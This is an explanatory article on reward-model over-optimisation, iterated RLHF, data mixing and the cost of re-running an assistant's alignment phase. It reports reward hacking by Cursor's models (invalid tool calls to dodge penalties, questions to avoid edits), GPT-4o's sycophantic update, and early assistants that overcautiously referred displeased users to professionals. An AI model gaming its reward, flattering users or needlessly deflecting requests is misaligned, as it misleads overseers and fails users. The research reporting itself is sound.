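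If it is right, a new use should bring the peak closer, because the assistant's responses are out of distribution from the start. A larger assistant wouldn't help much, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. Larger reward models and more comparisons did help, although reward models of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

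Training the policy directly on preference pairs, as direct preference optimisation (DPO) does, skips the reward model but doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also described how win rates changed with KL divergence under DPO and similar methods.

### How far the preference data will stretch

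Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They then prove that a policy trained on M comparisons, within a KL budget of K, can't gain more than

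σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The product pM is roughly the number of comparisons that bear on that prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this ceiling and risks over-optimisation.

With 1,000 relevant comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6. With 10,000, it is 9.9, and the maximum gain is only 14% higher. With no relevant comparisons, the maximum gain is zero, however many comparisons the developer has on other subjects. That last result is too pessimistic for real reward models, which can transfer some of what they learned about deliveries to refunds. The theory assumes independent draws, which rules out this transfer.

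To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest gain on new prompts grew in proportion to √(ln M), with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) and ln M fitted about equally well, so the experiment supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. They also picked the best n for each proxy using the gold reward, which a developer with only a proxy can't do.

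The retailer's first few thousand comparisons about refunds will probably help far more than another hundred thousand about deliveries. After that, each additional refund comparison helps less.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

A new use can change what customers ask, how the assistant replies, or both. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) separated these effects in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a reward model that could judge English summaries and used software to translate the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The table shows how often the model still preferred the right summary. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

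| Prompt | Summary | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses did more harm than unfamiliar prompts. Some of the harm may come from the translation software, which could make a good summary harder to tell from a slightly worse one.

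In a second test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced random words. With a few changes to the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. With many changes, its confidence fell too. This is a problem for training because a policy moves away from familiar responses gradually and spends much of its time in the range where the reward model is inaccurate but still fairly confident.

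Scrambling the prompts had surprisingly little effect, even when they became random. The reward model apparently scored the summaries largely without regard to the prompts. That may work tolerably for summaries, since a clumsy sentence is a bad sign in any context, but it would be useless for refunds, where the same tool call can be right for one order and wrong for the next. The retailer can check whether its reward model ignores context by having it score the same response with two different order records.

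The study used one small reward model from 2023. Newer ones score better on standard tests, but those tests can overstate how good they are. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), existing reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its easier predecessor. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts that express different users' preferences. The best model picked the right response from the candidates only 49% of the time.

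A reward model's benchmark score may not predict how well training will go. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), some reward models that were built from a different line of models than the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but lagged behind when used to train a policy with PPO. One likely reason is that best-of-n sampling only chooses among responses the starting policy already produces, whereas PPO keeps changing the policy so that it produces new ones.

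Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared separate reward models with the scores implied by DPO. Training with DPO gives a policy an implicit score for each response, β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), which a developer can use to label new pairs of responses. The two kinds of score were about equally accurate on familiar data, but the separate reward model was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons on data from other sources. After two more rounds of DPO on newly labelled responses, a 2B model reached a win rate of 13.9% against GPT-4 with labels from a separate reward model, and 11.1% with labels from its own implicit scores.

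*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reported results that partly conflict with this. Implicit rewards were less robust to changes in wording but did as well or better when the subject changed. A retailer that moves from deliveries to refunds faces both changes at once, so neither result is enough to decide which kind of reward to use.

### Collecting preferences on the newest responses

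If a reward model fails on unfamiliar responses, a developer can have people compare those responses and train the reward model on the results. Meta did this for its chat model *Llama 2* (2023), collecting more than a million comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected preferences on responses from the latest version, because a chat model's responses change as it improves and the reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on the new ones.

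Meta does not report the size of that decline, but its comparison with outside reward models offers some evidence. Open Assistant's reward model agreed with people on 67.7% of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data but on only 53.8% of Meta's helpfulness pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Part of this gap exists because Meta's pairs were harder to judge. Meta's own helpfulness model also did worse on them, at 63.2% compared with 72.0% on Anthropic's. But Meta's model dropped by about 9 points, while Open Assistant's dropped by about 14. The extra drop is what one would expect from a reward model that wasn't trained on this policy's responses.

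Up to the third version, Meta trained each model only on the best responses from the previous version. The third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems, and Meta fixed this by adding the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data. A developer that refreshes its data each round therefore still needs the old data.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what repeated retraining would achieve. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the gold reward increases by

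b · d · ln k.

The second stage adds 0.69 · b · d, the third 0.41 · b · d and the fourth 0.29 · b · d. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment with small models. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In each of four rounds:

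1. The latest policy, which had 410 million parameters, wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters marked the better response.
3. A new reward model with 70 million parameters trained on these comparisons, with or without those from earlier rounds.
4. PPO trained a policy against it.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar divergences. This held even when the reward model was trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, as many as in the first round, so fresh responses helped even without extra data. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, probably partly because there were more of them. Gains flattened after the third round, which roughly matches the shrinking steps Gao predicted. Some over-optimisation remained after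 the fourth.

Returning to the SFT checkpoint each round and training against the improved reward model gave the most reliable results. When training continued from the latest policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. That policy had already over-optimised, and its entropy had dropped too far for it to find better responses. Starting from a point between the old and new weights gave steady improvement but did not fix the worst runs. A corrected reward model may therefore not be enough to repair a policy that has over-optimised against an earlier one.

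Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging the scores or the weights of all the reward models trained so far. With 70M reward models, neither method did better than using the latest model. With 160M models, averaging the scores worked almost as well as pooling the data.

All four rounds used the same kind of instruction, so the experiment shows how to keep up with changing responses, but not with new uses. The retailer would also need refund requests among its prompts, and the assistant's own responses to them, because comparisons of another model's responses may not help much. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes an attempt to train a preference model on responses from several other language models, and warns against expecting such a model to judge the target model's responses well.

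Cheaper, model-generated labels can hide the same weakness. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), strong reward models trained on labels from weaker ones appeared successful on familiar data but failed to transfer to other preference datasets. If the retailer uses a small model to label its refund comparisons, it should test the resulting reward model on pairs that people have judged.

### What a verifiable reward solves

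A script that checks the shop's ledger scores refunds without the reward model's errors. A response's tone doesn't affect the score, and the script doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point. In the earlier example, the false promise would score 0 however charming it was, and stronger optimisation would only produce more correct refunds.

However, the script has to be given the right answer. This is easy in a simulated shop, because the developers wrote the orders and decided in advance who was owed what. In live service, the ledger shows that the assistant paid out £40 but not whether it should have. Someone has to settle that first, and it may be impossible to do so when the courier marks a parcel as delivered and the customer says it never came.

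A check also covers only what its author thought of. Coding has some of the best automatic checks, and developers still find loopholes in them. To train Composer 2.5, a model for its code editor, Cursor removed a feature from a working program and used the program's own tests to reward the model for rebuilding it. Cursor reports that creating such tasks at scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking.

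Some uses have no check. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes training Meta's models for conversation with AI characters, points out that social chat has ambiguous and subjective goals and lacks the verifiable rewards of mathematics or code. Much of the retailer's work, such as apologising for a ruined birthday present or calming an angry customer, is similar. If the retailer adds a reward model for tone to the ledger check, the total reward is again open to over-optimisation, at least in the part that measures tone.

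### When users liked the wrong thing

Live users can supply rewards for uses that no script can check. OpenAI tried this in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

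Some made-up scores show how this can happen without any signal being broken. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.7 and the ratings 0.3, the honest response scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.62. With equal weights, the flattering one scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65. Training then pushes towards flattery, although none of the original scores has changed.

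This fault differs from the ones Gao and colleagues measured, in which the proxies mispredicted the judge's scores. Even a model that predicted thumbs-up ratings perfectly would have rewarded flattery, because people do sometimes prefer it, so more ratings would not have fixed the problem. Gao and colleagues mention such a mismatch between what people mark as better and what they really want, and note that their experiments can't capture it.

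The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their doubts against the positive results and launched the update.

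The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage. If training has made a model better at earning users' approval, a test that measures approval will show an improvement. The testers' unease seemed like weaker evidence, but it did not depend on users' approval.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours and was possible because it still had the old checkpoint. OpenAI could change the prompt sooner because that required no new weights.

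In its first statement, reproduced on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch, even when A/B results look good. OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy.

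### Training on every keystroke

Cursor updates its models far more often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and users accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

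0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best if it shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further ones.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. The new one would make 79, and users would still accept about 30. The benefit here comes almost entirely from showing about 21 fewer suggestions that users would reject. The reward encouraged this, and it matches a plausible idea of what programmers want.

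Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Each five-hour cycle turns billions of tokens of user interaction into rewards. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

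Training also exposed two flaws in the reward. One arose because Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer wrote an invalid tool call, since they looked like useless data. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1 and the model has a 20% chance of success on a hard task. A genuine attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call scores 0 because it is discarded before the reward is counted. Training made genuine attempts less likely but didn't penalize invalid calls, so the model began to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

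The other loophole arose because part of the reward depended on the code that the model changed, and a clarifying question changes no code. Composer began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often the right thing to do, but the reward never made it a worse choice than editing, so without a fix the model would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits in its monitoring and changed the reward.

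Both problems came from outcomes that scored zero. The Tab reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but this is harmless because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. A programmer who asks for a bug fix and gets a broken tool call loses something that the reward failed to count. The retailer could easily make the same mistake by leaving out conversations that end with a transfer to a human colleague, and the assistant might then learn to hand over every difficult refund.

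### Fresh responses don't make a reward correct

Cursor's short cycle keeps its training data on-policy or nearly so, which avoids much of the instability that old responses cause. Jackson and colleagues add that older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still improves the objective. But every response that exploited the broken-call loophole came from the current model, and the short cycle got those responses into training sooner.

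It also got the correction out sooner. Cursor argues that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use because people trying to get work done will object, and each exploit then serves as a bug report. That is convincing for broken tool calls, since a programmer can see within seconds that nothing happened, but much weaker for flattery. GPT-4o's users were trying to get things done too, and in the A/B test they seemed to like the flattering model. Live users report the errors that annoy them, so the retailer could expect complaints about refunds it wrongly refuses but hardly any about those it wrongly grants.

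Meta used live feedback more cautiously in its work on AI characters, which Nie and colleagues describe. Between July 2024 and April 2025, it deployed eight new versions on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' judgments, because user signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering. Meta ended up using only two of the user signals it tried: whether a user continued the conversation and whether they gave a thumbs-up. It used these to choose examples for fine-tuning, and regards their use in reinforcement learning as an open question. It also filtered its comparisons by differences in length and number of emoji, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to score responses by either. It used a second type of preference model in evaluation to guard against reward hacking.

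Seven of the eight versions increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in the number of people engaging and 19.4% in how deeply they engaged. Across the whole project, the rate of violated character instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Nie and colleagues can therefore show that their training achieved its stated goal. But the A/B tests measured engagement, so a version that held people's attention in an unhealthy way would have passed them just as easily. Nie and colleagues assessed safety separately.

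The retailer also needs a separate measure for refunds that is never used as a reward in training. Experienced staff could review a random sample of conversations every week, including those where the customer left happy, and decide whether each refund was owed. If customers' ratings go up while the share of justified refunds goes down, the assistant is learning to please people at the shop's expense. The sample should stay out of the training data, because using the staff's decisions in the reward would stop them from being an independent check on it.

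## How is the alignment phase run again with new data?

Suppose the retailer runs the alignment phase again. Its current assistant learned from 1,000,000 example conversations. The retailer writes 20,000 new conversations about refunds, adds them to the old set and trains a replacement, while the deployed model keeps serving customers.

### The starting checkpoint and the new examples

The retailer has saved the pretrained base model, the old SFT checkpoint and the deployed assistant, and it starts from the base model. The base model has no behavior from the alignment phase that training must override, but the data then have to cover everything it should do as an assistant. Starting from the old SFT checkpoint would let the retailer skip most of the SFT, but that checkpoint has already learned to answer every complaint in words, so refunds would again be a second task learned after the first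 was finished.

Besides refund requests that the assistant should turn down, the new conversations should include some mistakes and their corrections. *GLM-5* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer Z.ai on its model of that name, describes how the company keeps the faulty steps in the text but excludes them from the training loss. Here, the training text would contain a refund call with the wrong amount and the tool's error message, but the assistant would learn to write only the corrected call.

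A script can run each example against a test ledger and discard the failures, but this can make the model worse. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), when Meta strictly filtered code examples for its Llama 3 models, benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate share of the hard prompts. Meta then revised some of the hardest answers until they passed. The retailer would be most likely to lose examples of split orders and payments made partly by voucher.

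### Merging the old and new sets

The old assistant handed refunds to a human colleague, so the old set contains many conversations that end in a handover. If there are 15,000 of these, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes them from the 20,000 new conversations in which the assistant calls the tool, SFT will teach the model to reproduce the two behaviors in proportion. The assistant will then call the tool in about 20,000 / 35,000 ≈ 57% of such cases and hand over the rest.

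The retailer can avoid this by putting the description of `issue_refund` into every new prompt. The assistant can then learn to use the tool when it's available and to hand over when it isn't, and the old conversations stay useful. The retailer only needs to remove the examples with the outdated refund window.

Refund conversations make up 2% of the merged set, or about 1.3 in a batch of 64. To raise their share to 10%, the retailer would have to show the model each one about 5.6 times per pass through the old data. Repeating them exactly risks making the model memorize the wording. In *Olmo 3*, a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) repeated some prompts up to 16 times but with different responses.

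They also tested how each kind of data affects the other skills. They began with 100,000 reasoning examples, added as many as 100,000 more from one category at a time, and trained a model on each mix. The table shows some of the scores.

| Training mix | Knowledge (MMLU) | Instruction-following (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning examples only | 52.4 | 35.7 | 19.0 | 35.4 |
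| With precise instructions | 64.1 | 70.4 | 34.2 | 25.0 |
| With ordinary chat | 58.3 | 48.8 | 38.5 | 28.7 |
| With safety examples | 53.8 | 40.9 | 33.0 | 31.7 |

All three additions helped with chat and instructions but lowered the coding score, even though the mix still contained all the original examples. The score on a second coding test barely changed when the precise instructions were added and rose by almost four points when ordinary chat was added, so the loss may be specific to the first test. Ettinger and colleagues kept at least part of every dataset they tested this way because each one improved at least one result.

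The retailer could run the same experiment on a sample of 100,000 old conversations, with and without refunds, before paying for the full run. It will probably have to repeat the experiment for later uses. Meta adjusted Llama 3's data mix in every round of training, repeating some high-quality sources and using less data from others.

### Fresh responses and new preferences

SFT on the merged set helps prevent forgetting, but it doesn't fix off-policy responses or a mistaken reward. The old preference data can't fix these problems alone, because the old assistant generated the responses and none of them contains a refund call.

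The new SFT checkpoint therefore generates several responses to each of a few thousand prompts, some about refunds and some about the old uses, and people compare the responses. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) compared its SFT model's responses with those of other models, which can also supply good answers that the SFT model wouldn't have generated. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to repeated preference training, notes that fresh data also leave fewer responses out of distribution.

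Old comparisons are still useful for training the reward model. In each round, Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on all the comparisons it had, but used mainly the newest batches for direct preference optimisation (DPO). A reward model only scores text, so a comparison of two answers about delivery stays informative whoever wrote them. DPO changes the probabilities of the responses in the pair, so it needs responses that the current policy might generate.

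In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested whether fresh comparisons help only because they add data. They trained two 52-billion-parameter assistants with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first assistant's comparisons were all of responses from an early model. The second's were split equally among responses from that early model, responses that a first reward model had selected, and responses from assistants already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. Both runs trained only for helpfulness, but the result is good evidence that the source of the compared responses matters as well as the number of comparisons.

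The reward model behind Anthropic's final assistants ranked 74% of the early pairs correctly but only 67% of the newest. Bai and colleagues attribute the drop to good responses being harder to tell apart. So a lower score on a new batch of comparisons doesn't necessarily mean the retailer's reward model has become worse. Reinforcement learning also makes responses less varied, so annotators have to compare responses that are more alike. Anthropic partly countered this by collecting comparisons from several snapshots of its models at once.

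Human preference data can come mostly from a few people. Roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of Bai and colleagues' data, and crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. A retailer that hires different annotators for the re-run could unintentionally change its assistant's manner.

### Reinforcement learning and the release tests

The retailer now has a retrained reward model for tone and a ledger script for payments. It runs reinforcement learning on refund and delivery prompts together, using responses generated by the current policy. In one stage of GLM-5's training, Z.ai mixed mathematics, science, code and problems that need tools in roughly equal parts, and reported steady gains in all four.

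Z.ai also drops responses that could distort the update. Because its training is asynchronous, several versions of the model may write parts of one long response. Z.ai discards the response if the oldest version is too far behind. It also discards responses that failed because the test environment crashed. If the simulated shop's ledger goes offline in the middle of a refund, the assistant has made no mistake, and a low reward would teach it to avoid refunds.

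Before release, the retailer compares the new assistant with the deployed one on refunds and every old use. It needs to know how much scores vary by chance. When Ettinger and colleagues repeated their tests, the standard deviation was 1.24 points on AlpacaEval and 0.22 on MMLU. Both models' scores vary, so the difference between them on AlpacaEval has a standard deviation of about 1.24 · √2 ≈ 1.75. A one-point drop on AlpacaEval could therefore easily be due to chance, but the same drop on MMLU would be worth investigating.

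A developer who re-runs the phase many times and chooses the data mix by the same tests each time will gradually fit the mix to those tests. Lambert and colleagues kept a second set of tests that they didn't look at during development. The retailer could likewise hold back a few thousand conversations about each use. Its set should also include requests that the assistant must refuse, which Lambert and colleagues' second set lacked.

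### Do published recipes restart or continue?

When a report says that each round builds on the last, it may mean that training continues from the previous round's weights, or only that it uses data from the previous round. A developer can discard the previous model's weights and still train the next model on responses the previous one generated.

Bai and colleagues trained a new model in each iteration instead of training the same one further. All their policies started from the same snapshot, a model already trained to behave as if prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. About once a week for five weeks, they added new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and then trained new policies. They ended with about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

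Llama 3 went through six rounds of alignment. Meta says it trained the reward model and the SFT model from the pretrained checkpoint, trained the SFT model further with DPO, and repeated these steps in each round with data from the latest models. This suggests that every round restarted from the pretrained weights, but Meta doesn't say so explicitly. When discussing coding data, Meta also describes each round as building on the previous one, which makes the procedure less clear, though this apparently refers to better models writing better training examples.

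Many newer recipes use a single pass with more stages. The 32B version of Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model, started from the institute's own base model and went through SFT on about 2.25 million examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For its successor, Olmo 3.1 Think, the researchers continued the best reinforcement learning run from step 750 to step 2,300. Olmo 3 Instruct answers without a long chain of reasoning. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), its SFT started from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint and used about 2.2 million examples, including tool calls.

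| Model | Rounds | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistants (2022) | About weekly for five weeks | The same early snapshot each time |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Six | Apparently the pretrained model each time |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | One pass | Llama 3.1 base model |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | One pass | Its own base model |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | One pass | Olmo 3 Think's SFT checkpoint |
| Olmo 3.1 Think (2025) | A longer last stage | Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning run |
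| GLM-5 (2026) | One pass | A new base model |

These recipes show that developers can make both approaches work, but they weren't experiments comparing the two. The closest thing to a direct test is still the small-model experiment by Wolf and colleagues, in which returning to the SFT checkpoint each round gave the most reliable results.

### Forgetting within a single run

Re-running the alignment phase is only partly joint training. SFT uses all the data at once, but the later stages run in sequence, and each can undo some of what the previous one achieved. Hou and colleagues argue that developers should therefore measure forgetting across all of post-training rather than at any single step.

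The 32B Olmo 3 reasoning model scored 69.1 on the chat test AlpacaEval after SFT and 78.6 after DPO. Its score fell to 74.2 after reinforcement learning, then to 69.1 after the longer run for Olmo 3.1. Over that longer run, the score on IFBench, a hard test of instruction-following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and the safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Most developers would accept a lower chat score for these gains, but one who cared mainly about pleasant conversation might not.

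*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a well-chosen order for an NVIDIA model's reinforcement learning stages greatly reduced forgetting but didn't eliminate it. Some stages with verifiable rewards shortened the model's reasoning, which could make it worse at math, and training on human preferences could weaken its instruction-following.

NVIDIA and Z.ai both added a stage of distillation to repair such losses. In Z.ai's version, the final checkpoints of earlier stages act as teachers. The current model writes a response to a prompt from one of those stages, and each token receives the advantage

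A_t = log( π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) / π(y_t | x, y_<t) ).

If refund training has cut the probability of a good first token in a delivery answer from 0.8 to 0.2, that token gets an advantage of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and the update makes it more likely again. A token whose probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.5 gets an advantage of ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61, and the update makes it less likely. One response per prompt is enough because each token is compared with the teacher rather than with other responses.

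*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) interprets Z.ai's teacher as a memory of an earlier training stage. The retailer could save a checkpoint after each stage to use as a teacher. But a teacher can only restore abilities it has, so the checkpoint from before refund training can't help with refunds.

### What re-running costs

Now let the retailer add five new uses, one after another, with 20,000 examples each. If it continues from the deployed model every time and trains only on the new data, SFT covers 100,000 examples in total. A single re-run after the fifth addition covers 1,100,000. A re-run after every addition covers

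1,020,000 + 1,040,000 + 1,060,000 + 1,080,000 + 1,100,000 = 5,300,000 examples,

which is 53 times as many as continuing.

Figures in the Olmo 3 report give a rough estimate of the cost. One SFT run for the 32B model took 36 hours on 256 GPUs, or 9,216 GPU hours. At the report's price of $2 per GPU hour, that is about $18,400 for 2.25 million examples, each used twice, or 0.8 cents per example. The examples contain long chains of reasoning, so customer-service conversations should cost less. Ettinger and colleagues ran four such jobs to compare learning rates, for a total of about $74,000. Meta found that one group of settings worked well across rounds and data mixes, so the retailer may not need to repeat that search each time.

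The remaining prices here are invented. Producing and checking an example costs $1, a human comparison costs $2, and testing a release costs $20,000. Every new use needs 5,000 comparisons. Every re-run needs another 5,000 on the old uses, because the new SFT checkpoint will phrase its answers differently even on those. Reinforcement learning costs $50,000 in a full re-run and $10,000 for one new use alone.

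| | Continue five times | One re-run at the end | Re-run after every addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | 100,000 | 1,100,000 | 5,300,000 |
| SFT computing | $1,000 | $9,000 | $43,000 |
| Writing examples | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Comparisons | $50,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | $50,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Testing | $100,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $301,000 | $239,000 | $593,000 |

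At these prices, five re-runs cost about twice as much as continuing, not 53 times as much, so the number of SFT examples is a poor guide to the budget. The single re-run is cheapest because the retailer tests only one release. Other prices could change this ranking.

The extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think took 21 days on 224 GPUs, which comes to about $226,000 at the same hourly price, or twelve times the cost of one SFT run. Lambert describes training on human preferences as far more costly than simple instruction tuning in computing, data and time. Evaluation took 10% to 20% of the computing budget while Ettinger and colleagues were developing their recipe on 7B models, partly because reasoning models write such long answers.

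### What a re-run leaves unsolved

Joint training can't satisfy two goals that contradict each other. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Some of their early assistants put too much weight on harmlessness and told users who expressed any displeasure to seek professional help. Anthropic partly solved this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

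The conflict affected larger models less. When Anthropic made harmlessness count ten times as much in training the reward model, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% with 52 billion. Many new skills don't conflict with old ones. For example, adding comparisons of summaries didn't make the large reward models worse at judging helpfulness and harmlessness. Handling refunds probably conflicts with the old skills only in part. Calling a tool correctly shouldn't interfere with delivery answers, but being strict about refunds may well conflict with being generous to upset customers, and someone at the shop has to decide which matters more.

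A re-run also changes the assistant's behaviour in unintended ways. Suppose the old and new assistants both answer 95% of delivery questions correctly, but make entirely different mistakes. Then 5% of all delivery questions used to get a correct answer and now get a wrong one, though the average is the same. Deliberate changes in style can also cause problems. Z.ai made GLM-5's chat responses more concise than those of GLM-4.5, which many users may like, but a program that relies on the old layout could fail. The retailer can look for such changes by running both assistants on the same logged requests and reading the pairs of answers that differ most.

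Waiting to cover several new uses in one re-run also causes delay. If a new use comes up every two months and the retailer re-runs only after the fifth, customers wait eight months for the first. The re-run itself takes time too. Post-training for the 32B version of Olmo 3 Think took about nine days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, after the researchers had worked out the recipe on smaller models. At least one of those days was lost to instability during reinforcement learning. Collecting comparisons takes even longer if the annotators aren't ready. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, calls repeated rounds of sampling, labelling and retraining effective but expensive and slow. A developer with annotators already at work can move faster, as Anthropic did with its weekly schedule in 2022.

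This assumes that the old data still exist and that the developer may still use them. Customers may have asked the shop to delete their conversations, or the licence for a purchased dataset may have expired. Ettinger and colleagues excluded examples with non-commercial or unclear licences when they built their SFT set. A developer that only discovers such a problem at the second run has to replace the data or accept the loss of whatever the model learned from them.

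A retailer that fine-tuned a supplier's model may never have had the alignment data. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues noted that no developer of a top-50 model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released that model's post-training data. Sometimes the starting checkpoint is also unavailable, as with Qwen3-32B, which was released without its base model. The retailer could start again from a fully open model such as Olmo 3, whose developers published the data and checkpoints, but that would replace the supplier's assistant instead of repeating its alignment phase. Otherwise, the retailer has to wait for the supplier's next version and fine-tune that on its own refund data.

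## Can a new use be added without running the whole phase again?

A full re-run protects old abilities by training on everything again, so the developer needs the old data, new comparisons and another round of reinforcement learning. Other methods try to keep those abilities with less data and less training.

### Training a skill separately and merging it

*Merge to Learn* (Morrison, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared one such method, merging, with continued fine-tuning and full retraining. The researchers trained the pretrained model Llama 2 7B on 275,000 general instructions to make an assistant, Tülu. They had removed most of the science, coding and refusal examples from those instructions, which left Tülu room to improve in those areas. They then added three skills: understanding scientific papers, coding and refusing harmful requests.

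For continued fine-tuning, they trained Tülu on the new data alone. For retraining, they went back to Llama 2 and trained it on the old and new data together. For merging, they trained a separate copy of Llama 2 on the new data only, subtracted the original Llama 2 weights from the result, and added a fraction ω of the difference to Tülu:

θ_merged = θ_Tülu + ω · (θ_new − θ_Llama)

The table shows the results for science. The step counts cover all five variants that they tried of each method.

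| Method | General tests | Science tasks | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu before | 49.9 | 27.9 | – |
| Continued fine-tuning | 33.7 | 40.6 | 1,005 |
| Retraining | 50.6 | 37.8 | 11,766 |
| Merging | 47.1 | 38.2 | 479 |

Merging kept most of Tülu's general ability and took 4% as many steps as retraining. That percentage depends on the search for good settings, because trying five data mixes takes five retraining runs, while one merging run is enough to try any number of values for ω. A single retraining run on all the data would take about 2,600 steps, 5.5 times as many as merging.

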